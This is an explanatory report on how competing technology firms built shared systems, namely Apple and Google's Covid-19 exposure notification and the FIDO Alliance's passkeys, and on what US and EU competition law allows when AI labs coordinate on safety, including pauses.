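# Rival technology firms building shared emergency standards, as a precedent for AI safety coordination

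## Why rivals cooperate on shared systems, and what competition law allows

Competing companies sometimes build a technical system together or agree on one specification that all of them implement. Much of the internet depends on this kind of cooperation. A web page opens in any browser, for example, because the browser makers follow the same published rules. This work usually takes years of committee meetings, but public pressure can speed it up. In the spring of 2020, Apple and Google, whose operating systems run nearly all the world's smartphones, took only weeks to build a joint system that let phones warn their owners of contact with someone who had Covid-19.

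Apple and Google built a joint system within weeks, which raises the question of what their example shows about frontier AI labs, the companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These labs compete hard, and many researchers worry that the competition leaves too little time for safety.

Much depends on what the labs would cooperate on. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2025) lists several possibilities, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents, pooling computing power, writing standards and pausing development together. For most purposes, these fall into four kinds of cooperation. Rivals can adopt a shared standard, a published technical specification that all of them implement, as Apple, Google and Microsoft did with passkeys, a replacement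 for passwords. They can run shared infrastructure, such as the public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. They can exchange information, as software companies do when they warn one another of a security flaw before announcing it. And they can agree to hold back, so that each produces, releases or develops less than it would alone.

The 2020 phone system was a shared standard with some infrastructure attached, and neither company sold fewer phones because of it. It is therefore weak evidence that rivals can agree to hold back, as AI labs would in a coordinated delay, where they agree to postpone or limit the development, testing or release of models. A shared standard can also be an agreement to delay, for example if labs adopt a rule that no model may be released until it passes a certain test, knowing that their next models will fail it.

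### What makes cooperation hard or easy

Safety work often runs into a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it gains by defecting. A lab that spends three extra months testing a model while its rivals ship theirs bears all the losses from the delay and gets only part of the benefit. Amanda Askell and colleagues described the race to the bottom on AI safety in these terms in 2019, and Felstead bases his case for cooperation on their description.

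Network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, can make the problem much milder. For example, a Covid-19 warning system that worked only between iPhones would have missed every encounter with an Android phone, so Apple and Google each had a selfish reason to want the other to take part. A company that abandons a compatibility standard mostly hurts its own customers, but it may well win customers from its rivals by abandoning an agreement to be cautious.

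A gatekeeper also helps. This is a firm whose product others must go through, so that firm can enforce a rule alone. If Google's Chrome browser refuses to trust certificates that are missing from the public logs, website owners have little choice but to get logged ones, and nobody has to persuade thousands of them to act against their own interest.

### Agreements in restraint of trade

Any of this can bring competitors into conflict with antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States. The central American provision is section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which Congress passed in 1890. It outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and, for an individual, up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Because every contract restrains somebody, section 1 read literally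 would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, and courts have long applied it only to unreasonable restraints.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the department can bring criminal ones. Even if neither agency objects to rivals cooperating, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust suits and can ordinarily recover three times their losses.

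Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A firm that decides by itself to delay a product does not violate it, and neither do rivals that merely watch each other and behave alike. Gatekeepers therefore have a legal advantage as well as a practical one, because a browser maker that sets its own rule for certificates has made no agreement with its competitors. Section 2, on monopolisation, may still limit what a dominant firm can do.

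Where there is an agreement, courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, some kinds of agreement are illegal without any inquiry into their effects. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements to divide markets or restrict output normally get the same treatment. Good motives do not help: Felstead cites a federal appeals court's ruling of 2022 that a trial court would have erred by even considering the claimed benefits of a price-fixing scheme. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, the court examines the agreement in detail and weighs its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. (Courts sometimes take a "quick look" that falls between the two, when the harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.)

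Standard-setting usually comes under the rule of reason, because some products cannot exist unless competitors agree on something. In a 1984 case on college football, the Supreme Court noted that teams must agree on the size of the field and the number of players, or there is no game to sell. Similarly, a passkey is of little use if every phone maker invents its own format. Alden Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, adds in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that standards can lower costs, help new firms enter a market and make it easier for customers to switch. He would also apply the rule of reason to common methods for testing AI models and reporting incidents, but not to "naked" agreements on price or output, meaning those with no legitimate joint project behind them.

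Standards can also do harm, for instance when established firms write requirements that only they can meet. An antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Sharing information is also a risk. A court is unlikely to object if rivals share details of a security flaw, but it might object if they share projected release dates or pricing plans, which make it easier for them to stop competing without agreeing to. Felstead points out that AI labs would find it hard to separate these kinds of information, since a lab that tests a rival's unreleased model may learn a good deal about the rival's plans.

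Output restraints, in which competitors agree to produce, release or develop less than each would alone, are the legally dangerous kind of agreement. Cartels restrict output because scarcity raises prices, and to outsiders an agreement to slow down for safety can look just like an agreement to slow down for profit. In September 2026, private plaintiffs alleged in court that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

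The form of a pause matters a great deal here. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, other developers should also pause work on similar models, and they described four ways to arrange it. Felstead goes through them in turn:

- If each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure and with no understanding between them, there is little antitrust risk.
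- If the labs sign a contract to pause, they risk condemnation under the per se rule.
- If each lab signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a rival's failure, the arrangement may still work as a joint restraint. The auditor's independence would give the labs an argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

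The same three months of waiting can be lawful or a possible felony, depending on how the labs came to wait. The possible felony is a little less clear-cut, because courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, and no court has much experience with AI pauses. But even then the court would apply the rule of reason, under which the labs would have to show a benefit to competition, and it is very doubtful that fewer accidents would count as one.

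### Routes to legal comfort

Firms that want to cooperate need not guess at what competition law allows. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing avenues leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the recent debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. However, none of the main avenues amounts to permission to cooperate.

The most direct way for firms to find out whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a planned collaboration is to request a business review letter. Under the department's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, firms must ask before they act and disclose everything relevant, including any oral understandings. The request and the reply normally become public. The department generally gives one of three answers: it has no present intention to sue, it declines to state its intentions, or it will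 sue if the plan goes ahead. Even after the first answer, it remains free to change its mind. According to the same document, however, the department had never brought a criminal case against firms that received that answer after full disclosure.

The department issued more than 150 of these letters between 1991 and 2021 and generally took three to six months over each, according to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The programme then lay dormant until a department official announced its return on 8 July 2026. Felstead, writing in 2025, saw no legal barrier to AI labs requesting a letter and guessed that they had not done so because they feared a non-answer, but the dormancy may be a simpler explanation. Morrison Foerster doubts that the short-staffed department will keep to its old pace, and three to six months is already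 longer than Apple and Google took to build their whole system. The Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* does list expedited procedures for emergencies, namely hurricanes and Covid-19. A letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

The FTC can issue advisory opinions, which serve much the same purpose. The full Commission may issue one when proposed conduct raises a new or important question. It can withdraw the opinion later, but it will not act against a firm that disclosed the facts, relied on the advice in good faith and stopped promptly when told to.

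Firms used to have general guidance as well. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would presume lawful, such as those whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to write new ones.

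Congress provided a more durable route to cooperation in 1984 with a statute that encouraged joint research. In 1993 it extended the statute to joint production and renamed it the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. Congress found at the time that firms might mistakenly think antitrust law hindered useful cooperation, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Cooperative Research* chapter. A 2004 law extended the statute to organisations that develop standards.

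The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* describes two steps of protection. The rule of reason applies automatically to any joint venture or standards body that the Act covers. If the venture or body also notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, generally within 90 days of starting, and the department publishes a notice, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. For a $10 million loss, the firms would owe $10 million plus interest and costs, when they might otherwise owe $30 million.

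This reduces the damages firms may owe but gives them no immunity, and the government can still sue. Its lawyers review each notification partly to see whether it merits a preliminary inquiry, according to the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division manual, *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. The Act's definition of a joint venture clearly covers joint testing and analysis but excludes agreements that restrict the members' own production, so an AI pause would probably fall outside it.

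The 2004 extension protects a standards body only if it is open, balances the interests involved, offers due process and appeals, and works by consensus. A closed group of three or four labs would struggle to meet those conditions. The extension also did not change the liability of the competing firms that take part, so a lab whose engineers help write an unlawful standard could still face triple damages.

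The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as those that limit production or technical development. It exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains. Firms generally must judge for themselves whether their agreements meet these conditions.

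Four questions apply to each precedent. What pressure were the firms under, and did it push them all in the same direction? What did they build, and did it require any of them to hold back? Who, if anyone, enforced it? And did they handle the antitrust risk by asking the authorities first, by designing the project to avoid the problem, or by going ahead and hoping nobody would challenge it?

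## Apple and Google's Covid-19 exposure notification system

In contact tracing, health workers ask people who test positive for an infectious disease whom they have met, then warn those contacts. In early 2020, this was too slow for Covid-19. Every case needed an interview, and patients forgot people or could not name strangers who had shared their train carriage. Several groups of researchers thought of using phones instead. Phones near each other would exchange short signals over Bluetooth, a short-range radio, so that a person who later tested positive could warn everyone whose phone had been close by, including strangers.

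### From an idea to a release in two months

One of these groups was mostly Swiss. The epidemiologist Marcel Salathé had looked at tracing apps in Asia, which tracked people by GPS and collected a lot of personal data. Edouard Bugnion, the first chief technology officer of the software company VMware, and the privacy researcher Carmela Troncoso set out to trace contacts without recording anyone's location. Researchers in other countries joined them, and their design became DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing). They soon realised they needed Apple's help, because Apple restricts how iPhone apps use Bluetooth. Bugnion tried to reach Apple through contacts in California, and the company called him back on 21 March, according to AppleInsider's *Profile of Apple-Google contact tracing API reveals how project started*, which summarises an article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

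Apple already had a few people working on the idea under the code name "Bubble", and Google had a similar project called "Apollo". Dave Burke, Google's head of Android engineering, contacted Myoung Cha, a strategist on Apple's health team, according to 9to5Mac's *CNBC details how Apple + Google partnership for COVID-19 contact tracing came to be*. Apple engineers volunteered their time, and within weeks dozens of employees were working on the project. Two of the company's most senior executives sponsored it.

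Accounts differ on when Google joined. MacRumors' *Report Details How Apple and Google Developed Contact Tracing API* puts it at the end of March, while AppleInsider reports that Apple had concluded by 5 April that Google had to take part. The two chief executives, Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai, gave their approval in an online meeting a few days before the public announcement.

That announcement, made on 10 April, described two steps (Apple, 2020). In May, both companies would release an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that health authorities' apps could call. In the following months, they would build the technology into their operating systems so that more people could take part. They published draft specifications the same day. The API came out on 20 May, forty days after the announcement and sixty after Apple's call to Bugnion. *Apple, Google's COVID-19 tracing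 tool is one big step closer* (Gurman and De Vynck, 2020) reported that 22 countries and several US states had requested and received access by then.

The second step, Exposure Notifications Express, came on 1 September. Morris (2020), in *Apple and Google expand digital coronavirus contact-tracing tools to help speed adoption*, counted only six US states that had managed to build an app, with 25 more in talks. The companies blamed much of the delay on a lack of technical staff. With Express, a health authority only had to supply its settings, logo and advice to users. Google then generated an Android app, and iPhones needed no app.

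### Why neither company could do it alone

About 51% of British smartphone users had iPhones at the time. If everyone took part and people met at random, roughly a quarter of encounters would be between two iPhones, a quarter between two Android phones, and half between one of each. Two incompatible systems would therefore have missed about half of all encounters, and a system that worked on only one company's phones would have missed about three quarters.

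Health authorities could not build reliable contact-tracing apps on their own. iPhones normally block an app from using Bluetooth unless the user is actively running it, and a tracing app is nearly useless if it stops working when the phone is in a pocket. Signals between different phones were also unreliable. Ramesh Raskar, who led a tracing project at MIT, called Bluetooth "very, very clunky" in Morris (2020), *Researchers working on 'contact tracing' say they welcome Apple and Google's help*. British officials later found that their own app detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones, while the Apple–Google system detected 99% of both, according to the BBC's *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model*.

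So each company needed the other. Apple's main concession was to lift its Bluetooth restriction for this one purpose.

The idea came from outside the two companies. Apple's Bud Tribble credited academic institutions in CBS News' *On the trail of COVID-19*, though it is hard to say which ones came up with it. Scott Leibrand and James Petrie, who worked on the tracing projects CoEpi and Covid Watch, were the first to describe this kind of anonymous system publicly, according to Morris, but Leibrand said that other teams had independently reached "nearly identical" designs. Michael Veale of the DP-3T group thought the companies' system came from his consortium's research. The researchers had worked out how phones could warn people without a central record of who had met whom, and the companies could put that design into nearly every smartphone.

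### How a phone detects an exposure

Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the method, which both companies followed. In outline:

1. Once a day, each phone generates a random 16-byte number, its daily key. It stores 14 of these, enough for two weeks.
2. The phone turns the daily key into a series of identifiers. It runs the key through a standard function to get a second key, and uses that one to encrypt the number of the current ten-minute interval, counting from the start of 1970. The result is another 16 bytes, which look random to anyone who lacks the daily key.
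3. The phone broadcasts its current identifier over Bluetooth, along with some encrypted data that includes the power of the transmission. It switches to a new identifier about every 15 minutes, at the same moment as it changes its Bluetooth address, so that nobody can follow the phone by either number.
4. Other phones nearby store the identifiers they receive.
5. If a user tests positive, the health authority confirms the result, for instance with a PIN code. The user can then agree to upload the daily keys for the days when they may have been infectious, typically the last 14. The phone uploads only its own keys and never a list of the phones it has met.
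6. At least once a day, every participating phone downloads the new keys, recomputes the identifiers that belong to them and looks for matches among the ones it has stored. It allows a discrepancy of up to two hours between the two phones' clocks.
7. When it finds a match, the phone decrypts the transmission power and compares it with the strength of the signal it received, which gives a rough distance. If the contact was close enough and long enough by the health authority's thresholds, the phone warns its owner.

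A day has 144 ten-minute intervals, so each daily key yields 144 possible identifiers, and 14 keys yield 2,016. A phone that switches identifiers every 15 minutes broadcasts only about 96 of them a day, but the key doesn't show which ones, so phones checking for a match compute all 144. Uploading 14 keys takes 224 bytes, compared with about 32 kilobytes for all 2,016 identifiers. If 10,000 patients each upload 14 keys, every phone in the system has to download 140,000 keys, or about 2.2 megabytes, and compute some 20 million identifiers.

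The server receives the keys of people who have tested positive, but no record of whom they met. Patients do lose some privacy. Once a daily key is public, anyone who recorded that phone's signals in several places can tell that they came from the same phone. They can link the signals for at most one day at a time, because each day's key is unrelated to the next. The companies introduced independently generated daily keys in a revision of 23 April; phones had previously derived them. In the same revision, they replaced the name "contact tracing" with "exposure notification", a fair description of a system that warns people but gives health workers no list of contacts to trace.

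The system's weak point was estimating distance. A body or a pocket can dampen a Bluetooth signal, and in the British tests the system sometimes could not distinguish a phone in a pocket one metre away from a phone in someone's hand three metres away.

### The terms for governments

Only national or state health authorities, and private developers working for them, could build apps on Apple and Google's system. An authority had to apply to both companies on official letterhead, according to Linux Foundation Public Health's *Getting Started*, a guide for the teams building the apps. One reason for the restriction was to limit false reports of infection.

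Under the terms Google (2020) published on 4 May, each country could have one app, unless it took a regional approach. The app could not request access to the phone's location, carry advertising or require personal data from people who wanted warnings. Authorities could use it only to respond to Covid-19, and the terms expressly ruled out using it for law enforcement or to police individual quarantines. The app needed users' consent and had to let them switch the notifications off. Apple had its own addendum to the App Store agreement.

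The companies made some concessions after hearing from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and others. From the May release, an app could ask users for a postcode or phone number, as long as they could refuse. In *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), Apple and Google also promised to make no money from the system and to disable it region by region when it was no longer needed.

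App approval is a strong way to enforce the terms, because an authority that broke them could lose its app, but someone still has to notice the breach. Two antitrust lawyers pointed out in Bloomberg Law that Apple had vetted a separate tracing app for North and South Dakota that turned out to be sharing data with a third party.

### The dispute with France and Britain

France and Britain wanted a centralised design, in which an infected person's phone uploads a record of the phones it has been near and a government server works out whom to warn. This gives epidemiologists more data. It also lets the server send warnings based on reported symptoms without waiting for a test result, which may save days when people are most contagious. But the government then holds a record of who met whom, which it or a hacker might be able to link to names.

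Both governments' apps needed to use Bluetooth in the background on iPhones. France asked Apple to allow this, but Apple refused. On 5 May the French digital minister, Cédric O, said that fighting the virus was "a matter for governments and not necessarily for big American companies" (Kar-Gupta and Rose, 2020, *France accuses Apple of refusing help with 'StopCovid' app*). His government scheduled a parliamentary debate and vote for 27 May and launched its centralised app in early June without Apple's help.

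Britain began testing its own centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May and abandoned the design on 18 June, as Germany, Italy and Denmark had already done. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said, "Our app won't work because Apple won't change that system," and added that Apple and Google's alternative could not measure distance well enough.

Critics charged that private firms had overruled elected governments during an emergency. An article in The Conversation described Apple as a gatekeeper that was "effectively dictating" privacy levels to governments. A ministry that wanted to reach the half of British smartphone users who had iPhones had to follow Apple's rules. Google was less strict about what Android apps could do, so Apple's refusal mostly decided the matter.

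Google replied that it and Apple had supplied only an API, after consulting public health experts in Britain and elsewhere. Health authorities still built the apps, set the thresholds for a warning and decided whether to launch. All of this was true, but it did not address the complaint from France and Britain, which wanted to decide where the data went and could not do so with the API.

When Apple refused a second exception to its Bluetooth restriction, it was already making one for its own system, so it effectively chose which design would work on an iPhone. This weakens a better defence of Apple, which is that it took nothing away from anyone. The restriction applied to apps in general, and France was free to launch an app under it, and did.

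Many independent researchers sided with the companies on privacy. Tina White, the director of Covid Watch, told Morris that her group had been trying to fight the centralised version, and that the companies' announcement had slowed a push for a central database in the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union cautiously approved of the joint design. Making an exception for France would also have made it harder for Apple to refuse governments with worse intentions.

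Apple and Google were probably right about privacy, but it is still uncomfortable that they made the decision, because a government that disliked their terms had no other supplier.

### Whether it worked

The best evidence comes from England and Wales, where the health service launched a new app on 24 September 2020, this time using the Apple–Google system. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its first three months. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly. About 560,000 users tested positive, 72% of them agreed to let the app warn their contacts, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings.

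About 6% of the people the app warned later reported a positive test, compared with 6.9% of the close contacts that human tracers found, so the app was identifying people at roughly the same risk. It also reached more people for each consenting patient, 4.4 compared with 1.8 for human tracers.

The number of infections this prevented is harder to estimate, and Wymant and colleagues tried two methods. One modelled the effect of the warnings. If 6% of 1.7 million warnings went to people who were infected, the app reached about 100,000 of them while they could still change their behaviour. The model assumed that quarantine was 61% effective at preventing transmission, and it counted the later infections that each prevented infection would have caused. The resulting estimate was 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quarantine.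 In one set of British surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said that they had followed the rules properly, while another survey found more than 80% adherence.

The researchers' other method was to pair neighbouring local authority areas that had similar numbers of cases before the launch, and check whether the area with more app users went on to have fewer cases. It did, and the difference implied that the app had averted 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases in the same period.

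Nobody assigned the app to areas at random, and people who download a tracing app may also be more careful in other ways. Matching areas by their earlier case numbers removed the link between app use and cases before the launch, but it could not rule out differences that arose afterwards. Such differences would make the higher figure too high. The lower figure may be too low because it leaves out users who kept their distance from others to avoid a warning. Wymant and colleagues thought the true number probably lay between the two.

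On 29 October 2020, a new version of the app lowered the threshold for a warning, and the number of warnings per case rose by a factor of 2.9. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the app's effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Users are unlikely to have become that much more careful in the same few weeks, so the increase is further evidence that the warnings themselves had an effect.

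Kendall and colleagues also extended the modelling to the app's whole first year, in which it sent about 7 million warnings. They estimated that these averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). They could not repeat the comparison between areas, because people were travelling more by then and immunity from vaccines and earlier infections complicated it. The estimate does not independently confirm the earlier result, because five of the eight authors had worked on both papers and the team included the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app. But even the low end of their range is a large benefit for fairly cheap software.

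Few other places benefited as much from the system, mainly because too few people took part. It records an encounter only if both people use it, so with random mixing it can record about 8% of encounters at 28% uptake and only 1% at 10% uptake. In practice, users cluster among friends and colleagues, which raises these shares. Early on, spokespeople for the companies cited an Oxford estimate that 60% of a population would have to take part to contain the pandemic. Many people took this as the minimum for the apps to be of any use, but it was the share needed without any other measures. Christophe Fraser, one of the Oxford researchers, later said that 15% uptake could cut infections by 15% and deaths by 11%.

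The United States lost months because each state had to arrange its own app. Even in England and Wales, where uptake was high by European standards, the number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June 2021 to 10.6 million that September. A surge in warnings that summer, which newspapers called the "pingdemic", may have discouraged people.

In April 2021 the research firm AppCensus disclosed that Android phones had been copying the system's identifiers into an internal log that some preinstalled apps could read. Google said it was issuing a fix. The cryptography was sound, but the promise to keep this data from other apps depended on each company's own code, which users had no way to check.

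England ended routine contact tracing in February 2022, and the app for England and Wales closed in April 2023.

### Competition law

Apple and Google, which together supplied the software for 99% of American mobile phones, agreed on a common product. On 24 March 2020, less than three weeks before the two firms announced it, the American antitrust agencies explained how they would treat such projects during the pandemic.

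In their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*, the Department of Justice and the FTC noted that joint research and development usually helps competition. They also considered it acceptable for rivals to share technical know-how where a collaboration needs it, rather than company-specific data on prices, wages, output or costs. For firms that wanted more certainty, the agencies promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information, whereas a business review letter normally took months. The department's answer would hold for one year, after which firms could ask to renew it. The agencies did not change the law, and warned that they would still pursue anyone who used the emergency as cover for fixing prices or cutting output.

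The Department of Justice answered the first two fast-track requests, both from medical suppliers, in five and six days, and approved them even though the firms had already begun to work together, according to White & Case's *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations*. The department had issued six fast-track letters by the time it published *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19*.

There appears to be no public record that Apple or Google asked for one. The department normally publishes both requests and replies, so they most likely went ahead without it. They may have seen little risk, because they were exchanging technical knowledge, published their specifications, charged nothing, and did not agree on prices or hold back products. Private app developers might have complained that two dominant firms had agreed to shut them out, but the companies could have answered that open access would have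 invited false reports of infection.

A good cause would not have protected Apple and Google if their project had broken antitrust law. The antitrust lawyers Meegan Hollywood and Adam Mendel reminded enforcers of this in Bloomberg Law, citing Supreme Court rulings from 1978 and 1986 against professional engineers and dentists. The project itself concerned the two lawyers less than the possibility that gratitude for it might make the agencies go easier on large technology firms.

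Both companies were under investigation at the time. The Justice Department was examining Google's plan to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, and the FTC had ordered Apple, Google and three other firms to hand over a decade of records on acquisitions they had not been required to report. In June 2020 the European Commission opened an investigation of Apple, largely over its App Store rules. None of these inquiries concerned the exposure notification system.

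## FIDO and passkeys, a shared replacement for passwords

Apple and Google built their Covid-19 system in an emergency, but they have also worked together on the weaknesses of passwords, a much older problem that never became an emergency. People reuse passwords, so a thief who steals a password from one website can try it on others. People also fall for phishing, in which a criminal sends them to a fake website and collects whatever they type. Technology firms, banks and shops have known about both weaknesses for decades.

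A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer creates for a single website and uses in place of a password. The FIDO (Fast Identity Online) Alliance, an industry body whose members include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several large banks, develops the shared specifications for passkeys. The Alliance began work in 2012, and passkeys reached ordinary phones about ten years later.

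### Ten years to a common login

The idea came out of a sales pitch by Ramesh Kesanupalli of the fingerprint-sensor maker Validity. He suggested to Michael Barrett, PayPal's head of information security, that PayPal's customers could log in with a fingerprint. Barrett wanted an open standard that would also work with competitors' sensors. According to the FIDO Alliance's own history, Kesanupalli then approached device companies and Validity's competitors. They settled on a design in which the fingerprint only unlocks a key stored on the device, and the key proves the user's identity to the website.

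Six companies founded the Alliance: PayPal, Validity, the computer maker Lenovo, the chipmaker Infineon, and two security firms, Agnitio and Nok Nok Labs. In their February 2013 launch announcement, *Lenovo, PayPal, and Validity lead an open industry alliance* (2013), they blamed the weakness of passwords on reuse, malware and phishing. That April the Alliance took on a second project, which Google had helped start, for small hardware keys that people use alongside a password. The Alliance published the first finished specifications for both projects in December 2014.

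Hardly anyone used FIDO's standards at first. Shamas (2026), the FIDO Alliance's marketing chief, recalled that in 2016 there were just over 100 certified products and only a few deployments. Websites gained little from offering a login method that most visitors' devices did not support, and device makers had little reason to add support while most websites did not offer it.

A browser that supports a login method makes it available to every website at once, so the Alliance took its work to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. In March 2019 the W3C adopted Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, as an official standard. WebAuthn gives every website the same way to request a key from a browser. Apple joined the Alliance in February 2020, the last of the big operating-system makers to do so.

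But a key stayed on the device that had created it, so anyone who bought a new phone had to enrol again at every website, usually by logging in with the old password first. In an interview summarised in Dock's *FIDO's vision for passkeys, digital identity and AI agents*, the Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said consumer websites had told the Alliance that this was a dealbreaker.

On 5 May 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly promised that, over the following year, they would let users reach their passkeys from all their devices, including new ones, without enrolling again (Apple, 2022). They would also let people use a phone to log in on a nearby computer, even if it ran another company's operating system or browser. Apple released its version that September and Google followed by December. Shikiar also gave credit to the word "passkey" itself. He estimated that hundreds of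 millions of people had already used the technology without knowing it, because every company called it something different.

So rivals can agree on a security standard without an emergency, but these companies took ten years, while Apple and Google took two months over their Covid-19 system in 2020. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Covid-19 system needed only two companies and some health authorities, while passkeys needed browsers, phones and thousands of websites. But syncing passkeys between devices, which seems to have mattered most to consumers, depended on just three companies, and they had no deadline.

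### How a passkey works

Each passkey is a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret, and anyone who has the public key can check those signatures but cannot make them. To set up a passkey at, say, bank.example:

1. The bank's website sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, and the name of its domain, bank.example.
2. The browser checks that the page the user is looking at really belongs to that domain.
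3. The user approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device creates a new pair of keys, files it under bank.example and sends the public key to the bank.

To log in later:

1. The bank sends a new challenge. The browser checks the page's address again, and the device looks for a passkey filed under bank.example.
2. The user approves as before. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page, and the device uses the private key to sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of this record together with a hash of the domain name.
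3. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent and that the address is its own.

A hacker who copied the bank's whole database would get only public keys and could not log in to anything with them. The device also makes a different key pair for every website, so users cannot reuse one across sites.

Suppose a criminal emails a bank customer a link to bank-secure.example, a copy of the bank's login page. If she logs in with a password, the criminal's software immediately enters it on the real site. The bank then texts her a six-digit code as a second check. The fake page asks for the code, she types it in, and the criminal gets into her account within seconds.

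The criminal can try to get past a passkey in three ways, and all of them fail. The fake page can request a passkey for its own domain, but her phone has none. It can pass on the real bank's challenge and request the bank.example passkey, but the browser blocks the request because the page is not at bank.example. If a faulty browser skipped that check, the bank would still reject the signed record because it would contain the fake address, which the criminal cannot correct without invalidating the signature.

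The customer does not have to notice anything wrong, which is the main advantage over training people to spot fake websites. However, as long as the bank still accepts passwords, an attacker can use the fake page to tell her that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for her password. Passkeys also do little against malware that has already taken over the device.

### What held the rivals together

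All the members were losing money to the same criminals, and none of them could expect to win many customers with a better login protocol. A private protocol would also have been nearly useless, because few websites would have supported it.

A website benefits from passkeys even if its competitors ignore them, which helped passkeys spread. In the FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), a confidential survey of nine member firms, participants reported up to 81% fewer help-desk incidents related to signing in. A shop that adopts passkeys early may start saving money sooner, unlike an AI lab that tests its models for longer than its rivals do.

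Governments later added pressure and became large users themselves. In January 2022 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to move their staff to phishing-resistant login by the autumn of 2024, and named WebAuthn as one way to do it. The deadline gave companies a reason to finish the work, but it doesn't explain why they started, because the work was already under way. In September 2026 Britain began offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of its central login service (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

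The Alliance also had to deal with the risk that a company could help write a standard, wait until everyone depended on it, and then demand royalties for a patent that nobody following the standard could avoid. Under the FIDO Alliance's *Membership Agreement* (2015), members promised not to enforce such patents against others in the same working group, and the board could extend the promise to anyone in the world. Since 2020, members who work on a specification or contribute to it have promised royalty-free licences to everyone, according to the Alliance's *FIDO IPR Summary for Proposed Standard Specifications issued after January 1, 2020* (2020). They can exclude particular patents only during a 90-day window. The promise covers commercial products only if they implement the whole specification.

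Under the 2015 agreement, a member that sued another for patent infringement for using a specification lost the protection of the other members' promises for that specification, unless the other side had sued first. Any large company that sold phones or ran a website would have had a lot to lose, so the Alliance did not need to police the promises itself.

A bank has to accept logins from devices whose makers it has never dealt with. The Alliance solved this problem by certifying that products are secure and work together. For fingerprint and face sensors, it relies on accredited independent laboratories, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance*.

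Courts usually judge standard-setting under the rule of reason, but regular meetings between competitors carry antitrust risk whatever the official agenda. Under the 2015 agreement, members could not discuss their own businesses' "product pricing, methods or channels of product distribution, any division of markets", how they allocate customers, "or any other topic which should not be discussed among competitors". The ban covered informal gatherings as well as meetings, and each company had to provide legal counsel to the people it sent. The FIDO Alliance's *Code of Conduct* still limits discussions to the Alliance's purposes.

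The same agreement let members develop competing specifications and did not require them to implement any specification or to announce or sell any product. These terms make it hard to argue that the members were restraining one another, so the members dealt with antitrust law mainly through the design of the organisation. But the terms also left the Alliance with no power to make anyone adopt passkeys, which is probably one reason adoption took so long.

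AI labs could copy most of these rules for a group that writes a common safety test, but not easily for a coordinated delay, which would require the labs to discuss release dates.

### How many people use passkeys

In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use, based on public data and its own deployment figures. It also published a Sapio Research survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries. 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and 49% regularly used passkeys when they were available.

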